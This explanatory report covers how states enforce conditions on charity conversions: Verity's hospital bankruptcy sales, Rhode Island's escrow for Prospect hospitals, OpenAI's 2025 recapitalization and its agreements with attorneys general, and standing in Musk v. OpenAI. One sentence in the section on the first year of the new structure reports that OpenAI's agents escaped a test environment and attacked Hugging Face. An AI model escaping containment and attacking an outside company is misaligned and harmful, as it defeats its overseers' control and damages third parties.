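Verity, previously called Daughters of Charity, was a nonprofit hospital system in California. In 2015 the hedge fund BlueMountain Capital took over its management, and Attorney General Kamala Harris approved the restructuring subject to conditions. Two of the hospitals, O'Connor in San Jose and St. Louise in Gilroy, had to provide emergency services and operate as acute care hospitals for ten years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge rejects attorney general's attempt to block sale of 2 California hospitals*. O'Connor had 21 conditions in all and St. Louise had 22, and they were supposed to bind "any and all current and future owners".

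Verity filed for bankruptcy in August 2018, three years into the ten-year term. It proposed to sell the two hospitals to Santa Clara County, which offered $235 million, according to the National Law Review. The county did not have to complete the purchase unless the court removed the conditions.

#### The ruling for the county

Judge Ernest Robles of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California approved the sale without the conditions. His *Memorandum of Decision Overruling Objections of the California Attorney General* (2018) gives three separate grounds.

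Robles first held that Harris's successor, Xavier Becerra, had given up the right to object. Becerra had told the county that the state would not enforce five of the conditions against it, and was still discussing the others. His office then said in a court filing that the attorney general "does not object to the sale". At the hearing, Becerra's lawyers called the filing "inartfully drafted" and said that they did object to removing the conditions, but Robles was not persuaded.

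The second ground was estoppel, a rule that can stop a party from reversing its position after others have relied on it. Robles found that the county and Verity had relied on the filing and would otherwise have argued harder against the conditions.

The third ground matters more for other cases, because it did not depend on the attorney general's mistake. Robles reasoned as follows:

1. The conditions were an interest in property. They obliged whoever owned the hospitals to provide certain levels of service, so they were financial obligations that came with ownership.
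2. A bankruptcy judge may remove such an interest if other law, in this case California's, allows a sale without it.
3. California's law gives the attorney general power to review a nonprofit hospital's sale to a for-profit company or a mutual benefit corporation. It does not cover sales to a county.
4. The attorney general had not identified any statute that extended the conditions to a buyer like the county. Writing "all future owners" into the conditions could not create a power that the legislature had not granted.

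The ruling was narrow. A for-profit buyer would still have faced the attorney general's review, because bankruptcy law allows a nonprofit to sell its assets only in accordance with the state law that governs such transfers. The public probably lost little in this case, since California counties must provide medical care for residents who cannot afford it. Becerra appealed, but the sale went ahead in the meantime, as Bloomberg Law's *Verity Health Hospital Sale OK’d Despite California’s Appeal* (2019) reported.

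#### For-profit buyers and the remaining hospitals

Verity's other hospitals went to for-profit bidders, and the first step of Robles's reasoning became important in those sales. In September 2019 Becerra approved the sale of four facilities to Strategic Global Management (SGM) with new conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Conditions on sale of 4 California hospitals endanger deal* reports that these required St. Francis Medical Center to stay open for at least ten years, Seton for six and St. Vincent for five.

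SGM had anticipated this in its contract, which listed the conditions SGM would accept. If the attorney general asked for materially more, Verity could ask the court to remove the extra conditions, and SGM could withdraw if the court refused.

Becerra was in a weak position to fight this. Verity was losing about $450,000 a day, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California's *Memorandum of Decision* (2019). If the buyer withdrew, the hospitals might close and the conditions would be worthless. In November 2019 Robles entered an order removing the extra conditions, and Becerra agreed not to appeal. SGM then argued that it still had time to decide whether the order was acceptable. Robles ruled that SGM had to complete the purchase promptly if the contract's other requirements were met.

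SGM never bought St. Francis, and in 2020 Verity sold it to Prime Healthcare Services. Becerra again asked for more than the buyer had accepted, and on August 12 Robles ruled for Verity. The next day Prime and Becerra reached a compromise, which appears in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California's *Order Approving Stipulation Resolving Debtors' Emergency Motion* (2020). Each year Prime would provide $9.35 million of charity care and spend $1,597,077 on other community benefits. It could pay for the other benefits entirely from grants, so they might cost the company nothing.

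In exchange, Robles withdrew the August 12 ruling. The final order preserved the attorney general's power to enforce the remaining conditions in California state courts. St. Francis therefore kept some protections even in bankruptcy, but Becerra obtained them by bargaining with the buyer, without a ruling that the state had a right to them.

### Money in escrow in Rhode Island

Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, used a different kind of protection. Prospect Medical Holdings, a for-profit chain based in California, owned two hospitals in the state, Roger Williams Medical Center and Our Lady of Fatima Hospital. In 2021 two of its part-owners wanted to buy out a private equity firm that held 60 percent of the company. Rhode Island's Hospital Conversions Act required state approval for the buyout even though the hospitals were already for-profit, so Neronha could set conditions on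 a deal in which many states would have had no say.

Neronha approved the buyout on condition that Prospect put $80 million in escrow, where a third party holds the money and releases it only on agreed terms (Providence Business News, *Neronha OKs Prospect hospital plan with $80M escrow provision*, 2021). The money was to cover operating costs and capital improvements at the two hospitals for five years (The Public's Radio, *Prospect Medical ownership change wins approval with $80M in escrow*).

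Neronha had doubted Prospect's finances from the start, and later said the escrow had "provided significant leverage" to keep the two hospitals operating, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office. In 2024 he approved a sale of the hospitals to the Centurion Foundation with 40 conditions. The roughly $45 million left in escrow would stay with the hospitals under the terms in the office's *Attorney General Neronha announces minor amendments to Centurion decision* (2024).

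Prospect then went bankrupt before the sale closed. Like Verity, it asked the bankruptcy court to approve the sale, but this time the state's conditions survived. The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office (2025) announced that, after several weeks of talks, Prospect had revised its proposed order so that the sale could close only if the parties met the conditions set by the attorney general and the health department. Rhode Island had a stronger legal position than California had in the Santa Clara case, because its statute covered this buyer. Neronha's office also stated its position clearly in its written response to the court, while Becerra's filing could be read the opposite way.

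While the sale was still unfinished, the state also made up to $3 million of the escrow available to keep the hospitals running through the end of November, according to Ocean State Media's *Roger Williams, Fatima hospitals to remain open through November*, which put the balance at $51 million. Neronha warned that the hospitals, which still needed an owner able to run them, would not survive without swift action.

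### What made a condition last

A measurable duty was easier to enforce, though a buyer could meet it in ways the seller had not expected. The Kansas City foundation could prove a shortfall because HCA had promised a number, but the agreement's wording let HCA count new hospitals toward it. Mission's contract listed what patients cared about but gave no quantities for a court to check. A useful promise would probably need both, such as a list of services with a minimum number of nurses or patients for each.

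A promise can expire before the courts rule on whether it was broken. Kansas City's case took more than seven years from lawsuit to appeal ruling, longer than any of the Massachusetts terms in the table above. Damages can make up for late spending, but a court cannot retroactively provide cancer treatment that patients needed in 2023. Promises about services therefore need longer terms than promises about money, or a faster way to settle disputes.

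The best enforcer, Kansas City's foundation, had both the right to sue and a reason to use it. Dogwood also had the right, but the attorney general had to step in, and HCA has used that fact to contest the case. Attorneys general can also change during a long case. North Carolina's lawsuit survived the change from Stein to Jackson, but a successor with other priorities could have dropped it.

Holding money outside the company also changes which side has to act. If HCA had left 5 percent of Mission's price, or $75 million, in escrow, to be released in stages as it met staffing targets, it would have had to show in a dispute that it had earned the money. Instead, the attorney general has spent three years trying to show that HCA broke its promises.

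These protections have a cost, because a buyer will usually pay less for a hospital that it cannot close or that requires a large deposit, and a lower price means a smaller foundation. Mission's board wanted both a large foundation and ten years of services, but HCA could not offer the same money for both. The seller of a hospital that is losing money may not be able to choose between a higher price and stronger protections. Verity's bankers contacted more than 170 potential buyers for O'Connor and St. Louise, and only the county bid.

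## OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its profit caps with ordinary stock. Everyone with a claim on the business exchanged it for shares in a new public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its right to all profits above the caps. In return it received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that could bring it more shares, and Class N stock, which lets it appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions, as state officials had done with hospital sales. OpenAI has published neither the caps nor the full terms of the warrant, so outsiders can only estimate whether the exchange was fair.

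### The plan of December 2024

In its first plan, OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn the business into a PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations". The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own staff and pay for projects in health care, education and science.

OpenAI's main reason for recapitalizing was to raise more money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By late 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI said that investors at that scale wanted conventional shares. It also said that the existing structure kept the board from directly considering investors' interests and made it hard for the nonprofit to do more than control the business.

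The need for capital explains the move to ordinary shares, but not why the nonprofit would have to give up control. A company can sell ordinary shares while a nonprofit appoints its directors, as OpenAI eventually did. The 2019 structure was designed to put the mission ahead of investors' interests.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a rich nonprofit on the side would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company". The News International reported that Musk was already suing to stop the change and Meta had asked California's attorney general to block it. Both had a commercial interest in slowing OpenAI down.

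The campaign Not For Private Gain had no such interest. In April 2025, its *An Open Letter* warned the two attorneys general that the plan would end their power to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. The letter also asked why safeguards that Altman told Congress in 2023 were important had become obstacles by 2024.

It was also unclear how much the nonprofit would receive. In January 2025 the press reported that it might get a stake of about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that this was 9 percent of the company at the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking, or 19 percent at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion.

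### Keeping control and dropping the caps

In May 2025 OpenAI changed course and kept the nonprofit in control, though it still planned to remove the caps. In a letter to employees, Altman called this "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler" (OpenAI 2025). Regulators had accepted a similar argument for Blue Cross of California and Empire. But a charity needs fair value in a swap as much as in a sale, and the nonprofit was giving up a potentially enormous claim.

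Altman justified dropping the caps by pointing to the growing competition to build AGI. If that competition made enormous profits less likely, the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps was worth less than in 2019, and a smaller stake would have been fair compensation for it.

Later that year OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the attorneys general to reject the plan. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI's nonprofit and business had clearly been operating together as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

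The nonprofit's stake in the final deal was worth more than four times the figure reported in January, partly because OpenAI's valuation rose and partly because the nonprofit's percentage grew. The Delaware Department of Justice listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among Attorney General Kathy Jennings's three aims in the review, but it did not explain in its announcement how the parties arrived at 26 percent.

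### What the nonprofit gave up and received

The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. These terms replaced the nonprofit's old rights as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A capped stake, reportedly about 2 percent | About 26 percent of the stock, with no cap |
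| Profits above the caps | All of them | No special claim, but a warrant for more shares |
| Control | The nonprofit managed the business | The Foundation appoints the directors who manage it, and has approval rights over safety |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No separate right to govern it |

The loss of management control matters for money as well as safety. Under the old structure, the mission came before profit in every decision. The PBC's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security, and can otherwise weigh it against shareholders' interests. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology now runs through 2032 and includes AGI, Fortune reported at the closing. The nonprofit can therefore no longer keep AGI off the market simply by declining to license it.

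#### How the warrant works

A warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price in the future. The Foundation's warrant pays only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 16.6 percent a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

Suppose that a share is worth $10 at closing, the set price is $100 and the warrant covers 100 million shares. OpenAI's description implies roughly these results on the expiry date:

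- At $99 a share, the Foundation receives nothing.
- At $150, each right is worth $50. Together they are worth $5 billion, or about 33 million new shares.
- At $200, they are worth $10 billion, or 50 million new shares.

OpenAI ties the payout to the share price at expiration, so the Foundation would receive nothing if a share reached $150 in the eighth year but fell to $90 by the fifteenth. The share price also rises more slowly than the company's total value when OpenAI issues new stock. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at closing. For the share price to rise tenfold, the company would have to be worth $5 trillion if it issued no new shares, or $7.5 trillion if it increased its share count by 50%.

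Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant would give the Foundation, which is supposed to stop unsafe releases, a large financial incentive to favor rapid growth.

### Was the exchange fair?

Let V be the total value the company eventually creates for its owners, and C the total of all investors' caps. The nonprofit traded its old claim, worth V minus C once V passed C, for a new stake worth 0.26V. The old claim and the new stake are worth the same when V is about 1.35 times C, because investors' caps then take up the other 74 percent of V.

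Take a hypothetical C of $1 trillion, and ignore the warrant and the nonprofit's small capped stake:

| Company's eventual value | Old claim | New 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8 trillion | Nothing | $208 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The exchange gives the public more if OpenAI does moderately well and far less if it does extremely well. The nonprofit also no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps. If the only possible outcomes were $0.8 trillion and $5 trillion, the old claim would have been worth more on average whenever the chance of $5 trillion exceeded about 7 percent.

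OpenAI could reply that investors would not have funded as much growth under the old structure. In the same illustration, suppose the company would have reached $1.2 trillion with the caps and $2 trillion without them. The recapitalization would then have left the nonprofit better off, with a stake worth $520 billion instead of $200 billion. But if the company would have reached $2 trillion anyway, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth $1 trillion, and the company would have to reach $3.85 trillion for the new stake to match it.

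#### The warrant, new shares and the real caps

The warrant would help only at the top of the range. At a valuation of $5 trillion, if the company issued no new shares, the share price would be ten times its starting level and the warrant would pay almost nothing. At $10 trillion, the old claim would be worth $9 trillion and the 26 percent stake $2.6 trillion. A warrant covering another 10 percent of the company would add about $0.5 trillion, far less than the $6.4 trillion difference.

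New shares reduce the Foundation's percentage. If later funding cut the stake to 20 percent, it would be worth $1 trillion at a company value of $5 trillion, instead of $1.3 trillion. This comparison overstates the harm, because new investors' money makes the company more valuable. Each new investor would also have had a cap under the old terms, which would have raised C.

The break-even value depends most on the size of the caps. Those reported in 2023 came to roughly $250 billion. If they were still the only ones and had stayed fixed, the break-even value would have been about $340 billion, less than the company was already worth when the deal closed. If they had grown 20 percent a year for a decade, they would have totaled about $1.5 trillion, and the break-even value would have been about $2 trillion. Investors who joined after 2023 would add to both totals. The same 26 percent could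 therefore be a poor price or a generous one, depending on terms OpenAI has kept private.

Microsoft's profit share was capped at $92 billion in 2023, or about $110 billion after one 20 percent increase. In the recapitalization, Microsoft exchanged this share for stock that Fortune valued at around $135 billion, with no limit on future gains. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, so the stock paid for more than the profit share. Further increases would also have raised the cap above $135 billion within three years. Still, the deal removed the limit on Microsoft's return and ended the nonprofit's right to the money above it.

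#### The published valuations

The only published values are for what the nonprofit received. OpenAI put the stake at $130 billion at closing. Its first tax filing since then lists the Foundation's equity at about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at about $26.8 billion, as of December 31, 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a New York Times report. These rights appear to be the warrant, which would then be worth almost a fifth as much as the shares.

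Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyze the transaction, but the Delaware announcement gives none of the bank's figures. OpenAI's board also had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. By contrast, when Maryland's insurance commissioner reviewed CareFirst's sale, the public could read the state adviser's price range and compare it with the offer.

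Not For Private Gain sensibly proposes comparing the stake and the warrant with what the old claim was expected to be worth. Anyone with the caps and the financial projections OpenAI gives investors could calculate that value. The group would be pleased if the stake and the warrant came close to it, but thinks this unlikely.

### What the attorneys general obtained

California's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding (MOU) that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office and OpenAI signed on October 27, 2025 (California Department of Justice, 2025). Delaware's conditions, which largely match California's, are in Jennings's statement of no objection.

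#### Appointing and removing directors

Only the Foundation's board can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. This power comes from the Class N stock, so the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the directors. Bracy and Orson Aguilar warn future investors about this in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations.

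The Class N stock also requires the PBC to get the Foundation's written approval before it can change the mission in the charter, sell the company or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, or give other new shares a vote on directors, with an exception for some ordinary stock.

According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote, removing a director over the objection of the Foundation, which holds 26 percent, would require the votes of about 90 percent of the other shares. If the Foundation sold half its stake, that figure would fall to about 77 percent. Selling shares to pay for grants would therefore weaken the Foundation's control somewhat, even though it could appoint replacements for any directors removed.

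#### Safety decisions

On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a member of the Foundation's board but only an observer on the PBC's board.

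A separate contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives the committee its approval right. OpenAI must send that contract to the attorney general, but the MOU does not require OpenAI to publish it, so outsiders have a hard time judging the limits of the committee's authority.

#### Notice and enforcement

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

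1. A change of control of the PBC.
2. A change to the mission in the PBC's charter.
3. A charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of Class N stock.
4. Moving either headquarters out of California.

The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense, and the 21 days do not start until the notice includes all the material facts. This protection is useful because the attorney general learned of the 2019 structure from a filing made after it took effect. But notice alone does not let the attorney general block a change. An attorney general who objected would normally have to go to court, and three weeks is a short time to prepare a case.

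Disputes under the MOU go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement has no end date and can end only if both parties consent in writing, so it is more durable than the hospital conditions that expired after three or five years. A future attorney general could still agree to end it, and members of the public are not parties to it.

Bonta's promise not to object depended on the information OpenAI had supplied, including its statement that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The MOU includes no finding by Bonta's office that the price was fair. Bonta could withdraw the promise if OpenAI left out a material fact, but undoing an exchange involving thousands of shareholders would be hard.

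### What the MOU leaves out

The MOU has detailed terms protecting the Foundation's control but almost none about money. It omits the 26 percent stake and the warrant, and it sets no amount or pace for the Foundation's giving. The Foundation could sell its shares at a poor price, or spend very little, without breaking any specific term. Its directors would still have general duties under Delaware law and the MOU to use its assets for the mission, but an attorney general would find those duties harder to enforce than a numerical requirement.

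California required more in 1996, when Mendoza held the California HealthCare Foundation to the 5 percent spending rule for private foundations. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity rather than a private foundation. The 5 percent minimum therefore does not apply to it, and the MOU does not impose one.

Under the MOU, the Foundation's board may also choose to give up the Foundation's Class N stock, which would end its power to appoint directors and its vetoes. The list of events that require notice does not include giving up the stock, though doing so could count as a change of control. Because control of a large company is valuable, giving it away could also breach the Foundation directors' duties to the charity. But most of the people who would make the decision also sit on the PBC's board, and the PBC's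 investors might well prefer a company that a nonprofit does not control.

### The first year of the new structure

#### The boards

At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI said this would avoid "fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. Critics see a conflict of interest, because the same people must decide, as the charity's directors, whether to overrule decisions they made as the company's directors. The MOU's remedy is annual training on the duties of each role, provided by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside counsel.

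By October 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year. David Vélez and Robin Vince, both from the financial industry, had joined both boards in July. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board, which met the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director about six weeks before the deadline.

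The *Report Card* is right that this is the bare minimum in number, but the choice of person was better than the number suggests. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to appoint a new director with expertise in the nonprofit's oversight work, and Christiano also joined the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano added that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

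The requirement that a majority of the PBC's directors be independent is also weak, because the board itself decides who qualifies. According to the *Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the MOU, and Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold personal stakes in Cerebras. OpenAI lists D'Angelo as independent. An outside body would be better placed than the board to decide whether these stakes matter, though they do not show that the contract was a bad deal for OpenAI.

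#### Responses from OpenAI and the attorneys general

In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI's chair said that the company had made several changes after its talks with the two attorneys general and that the changes had improved it. Bonta said that the concessions "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". Jennings warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" (Financial Times, quoted by Not For Private Gain).

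Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. It also said the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more actively than before, because they now had specific terms to enforce and regular meetings with the company.

There are signs of closer supervision. In July 2026 Bracy and Aguilar wrote that California's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. According to the *Report Card*, the office also announced an investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forty-two state attorneys general are separately investigating matters such as user data and the treatment of minors. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that OpenAI said it was cooperating with the 42-state investigation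 and would "engage constructively".

#### Grants paid

At closing, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical work to reduce the risks of AI, but it gave no timetable. This is only a pledge, since neither the MOU nor Delaware's list of commitments includes it.

The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and awarded about $41 million that year. Almost all of the awards came from the first round of its People-First AI Fund, which gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. A second round of $9.5 million brought the fund to its original $50 million.

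In March 2026 the Foundation raised its target, and Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in disease research, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tax filing. That is a large increase on 2025.

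An annual $1 billion is still small beside the Foundation's wealth, about 0.6 percent of the $167 billion it held at the end of 2025. At that rate, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend, and longer in practice because some of the money goes to programs outside the two areas. A 5 percent rule would have required more than $8 billion a year.

The Foundation has reasonable grounds for starting slowly. In March it was still recruiting senior staff and searching for an executive director, and a charity that multiplied its spending a hundredfold in a year would probably waste some of the money. Its wealth is also almost entirely in the stock of a company that isn't publicly traded. The two Blue Cross foundations in California, by contrast, received about $1 billion of their money in cash.

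Some critics also doubt that the grants will serve the public rather than the company. Not For Private Gain cites job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. It also warns that the Foundation may avoid funding safety research that could expose problems in OpenAI's models. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), which announced another $50 million in community grants for 163 nonprofits, partly answers the first concern by stating that recipients may choose any AI tool or none. The second concern remains, because the head of the AI resilience program, Wojciech Zaremba, is a co-founder of OpenAI.

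#### The stake and the stock offering

OpenAI has raised more money since the recapitalization, and the Foundation's current stake is unclear. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock offering in June 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Stan. A 26 percent stake would be worth about $222 billion at that valuation. *Is OpenAI’s new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* put the Foundation's worth at about $180 billion in 2026, which would be about 21 percent of $852 billion. New shares may have diluted the stake, or the estimate may rest on an earlier valuation.

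A stock offering would settle much of this. OpenAI would have to describe its ownership in a public filing, as Anthropic did, and EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to require full disclosure of OpenAI's governance risks. The Foundation could also sell shares at a published price, as the California HealthCare Foundation did with WellPoint. On the day of the recapitalization, Altman called an offering "the most likely path" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In September 2026, however, he said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it wanted to put AI safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*).

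The Foundation has almost all its wealth in one company, whose value can fall. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) was published alongside a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its projections. If OpenAI's value halved from its end-of-2025 level, the Foundation's shares would lose about $70 billion in value, almost three times what the Foundation has promised to give away.

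## Musk v. OpenAI: who may sue, and how soon

While the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk was trying to stop it in federal court. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million and argued that the gifts created a charitable trust, which would oblige OpenAI to use the money on his terms. He said those terms required OpenAI to stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. OpenAI answered that the money came without any such terms. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and no court has decided which side was right.

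### What Musk gave and what the founders said

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026. According to her ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), Musk gave OpenAI $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and paid $12.7 million for its offices until September 2020. OpenAI received about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, so more than 25% came from Musk.

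None of this cash went directly to OpenAI. At first it passed through YC.org, a charity that sponsored OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Musk then used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Someone who pays into such a fund gets a tax deduction at once and can recommend a charity to receive the money, but the fund owns the money and need not follow the recommendation.

Musk relied on messages between the founders as evidence of the terms. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes texts from 2015 in which Sam Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described plans for a "pure play" nonprofit that would distribute safe AI widely.

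The founders had a more explicit exchange in September 2017, while arguing over how to raise billions of dollars. Musk told the others to start something of their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Two months later Greg Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they said they were committed and became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie".

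The notes are damaging evidence about the founders' honesty with Musk, but weaker evidence that his gifts carried binding terms, because most of the money had arrived before the 2017 exchange. He gave just under $10 million after leaving the board in February 2018.

### When a gift creates a trust

In California, a charitable trust requires a donor who shows an intention to create one, some property, and a charitable purpose. OpenAI's main objection concerned the purpose. Nobody disputed that OpenAI's nonprofit was a charity, whereas the Texas insurer had disputed its own charitable status. The attorney general can hold any charity to its stated purposes, but a donor who wants to enforce a trust needs terms that apply to the particular gift.

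Gonzalez Rogers took the test from the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, the American Law Institute's summary of trust law. Under that test, a $1 million gift to a hospital creates a trust if the donor gives it to support medical research, but not if the donor gives it for the hospital's general purposes.

OpenAI's founding documents supported parts of both arguments. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation said that it was not organized for private gain and that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "will seek" and "when applicable" left OpenAI considerable room to keep technology closed. OpenAI amended the certificate in April 2020, and it now refers to distributing the technology for the public benefit and no longer mentions open source. Neither version, as the parties quoted it, ruled out a for-profit subsidiary.

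The tax documents supported OpenAI's case. Its 2016 application to the Internal Revenue Service for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with Musk. In its motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) added that its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and that Musk had access to them and never objected.

OpenAI also argued that Musk's supposed conditions only repeated its public mission. Every donor expects a charity to follow its mission, it said, so on Musk's theory any donor could claim to have created a trust. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this, reasoning that a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust even though such research is already part of the hospital's work. The question was whether Musk had in fact attached the two terms, and the evidence conflicted enough to need a trial.

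OpenAI's worry about a flood of donor lawsuits is reasonable, but the ruling limits that risk because a donor must still prove that they set the terms. Musk would also have had difficulty proving a breach, because "stay a nonprofit" could mean keeping only the legal entity or keeping the staff and technology in it too. OpenAI's nonprofit still exists, and OpenAI's lawyers stressed that its stake in the business was worth about $200 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued for the broader reading by comparing the arrangement to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The broader reading matters because OpenAI had moved all its employees, and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed by then, to the for-profit company.

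### Three routes to court

#### The attorney general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can each sue over a charity's purpose. California's can also authorize a private person, called a relator, to sue on the state's behalf. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, denied Musk's application to be a relator, and in April 2025 it declined to join his lawsuit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, pursued her own review. Both offices settled their concerns with OpenAI that October, in talks that did not include Musk. Authorizing Musk would have lent the state's authority to the owner of a rival AI company, xAI, so there was a good reason to leave the matter to the attorney general.

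#### Directors

California's classic case on whether directors may sue is *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964). A minority of the trustees of an osteopathic college sued the majority, who planned to turn it into a conventional medical school. Until then, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. The California Supreme Court let the trustees sue, partly because it was impractical for one official to do all the enforcement. The court also wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public, but trustees are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs.

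Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code now lets a nonprofit's directors and officers sue over a breach of charitable trust. Former directors do not qualify, so Musk lost this right by resigning in 2018. On the same reasoning, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost it when they left the board after the November 2023 crisis. This right is therefore least useful when a board has removed or replaced its dissenters.

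#### Donors

Donors' right to sue is the most disputed. Section 5142 also allows suits by anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. A reversionary interest is a right to get the gift back. Musk had disclaimed any such right and dropped his contract claim.

Under the older edition of the *Restatement*, which *Holt* relied on, the person who created a charitable trust could not sue to enforce it unless they had a special interest. Under the 2012 edition, they can. OpenAI argued that no California court had adopted the change. Gonzalez Rogers answered that California courts routinely follow the updated text and had let donors sue even before it. Her main example was a 2005 case in which a foundation that had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA sued because the university had not hired a qualified person.

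That precedent supports Musk only in part. The foundation's gift agreement set out detailed conditions and required the money to go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet them. Musk had no comparable document. The judge thought the right to advise the funds was similar enough, but an appeals court might disagree.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest by donating through intermediaries. It relied on *Pinkert*, in which a donor lost a suit against Charles Schwab's charitable fund over its fees. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished *Pinkert* because Musk was suing the charity that ultimately received the money, over advice that the intermediaries had followed. Otherwise, she wrote, a large share of charitable trusts would be much harder to enforce.

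Delaware law might have been less favorable to Musk. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court said that the founder of a charitable corporation gives money "outright to the corporation to be used for its corporate purposes", within the limits of its certificate and bylaws. Under that approach, a founder's private understanding matters little unless the founding documents include it. OpenAI argued that section 5142 could not apply to a Delaware corporation, because the law of the state of incorporation normally governs a company's internal affairs. Gonzalez Rogers applied California law anyway because OpenAI had its headquarters, charitable assets and most of its activities there.

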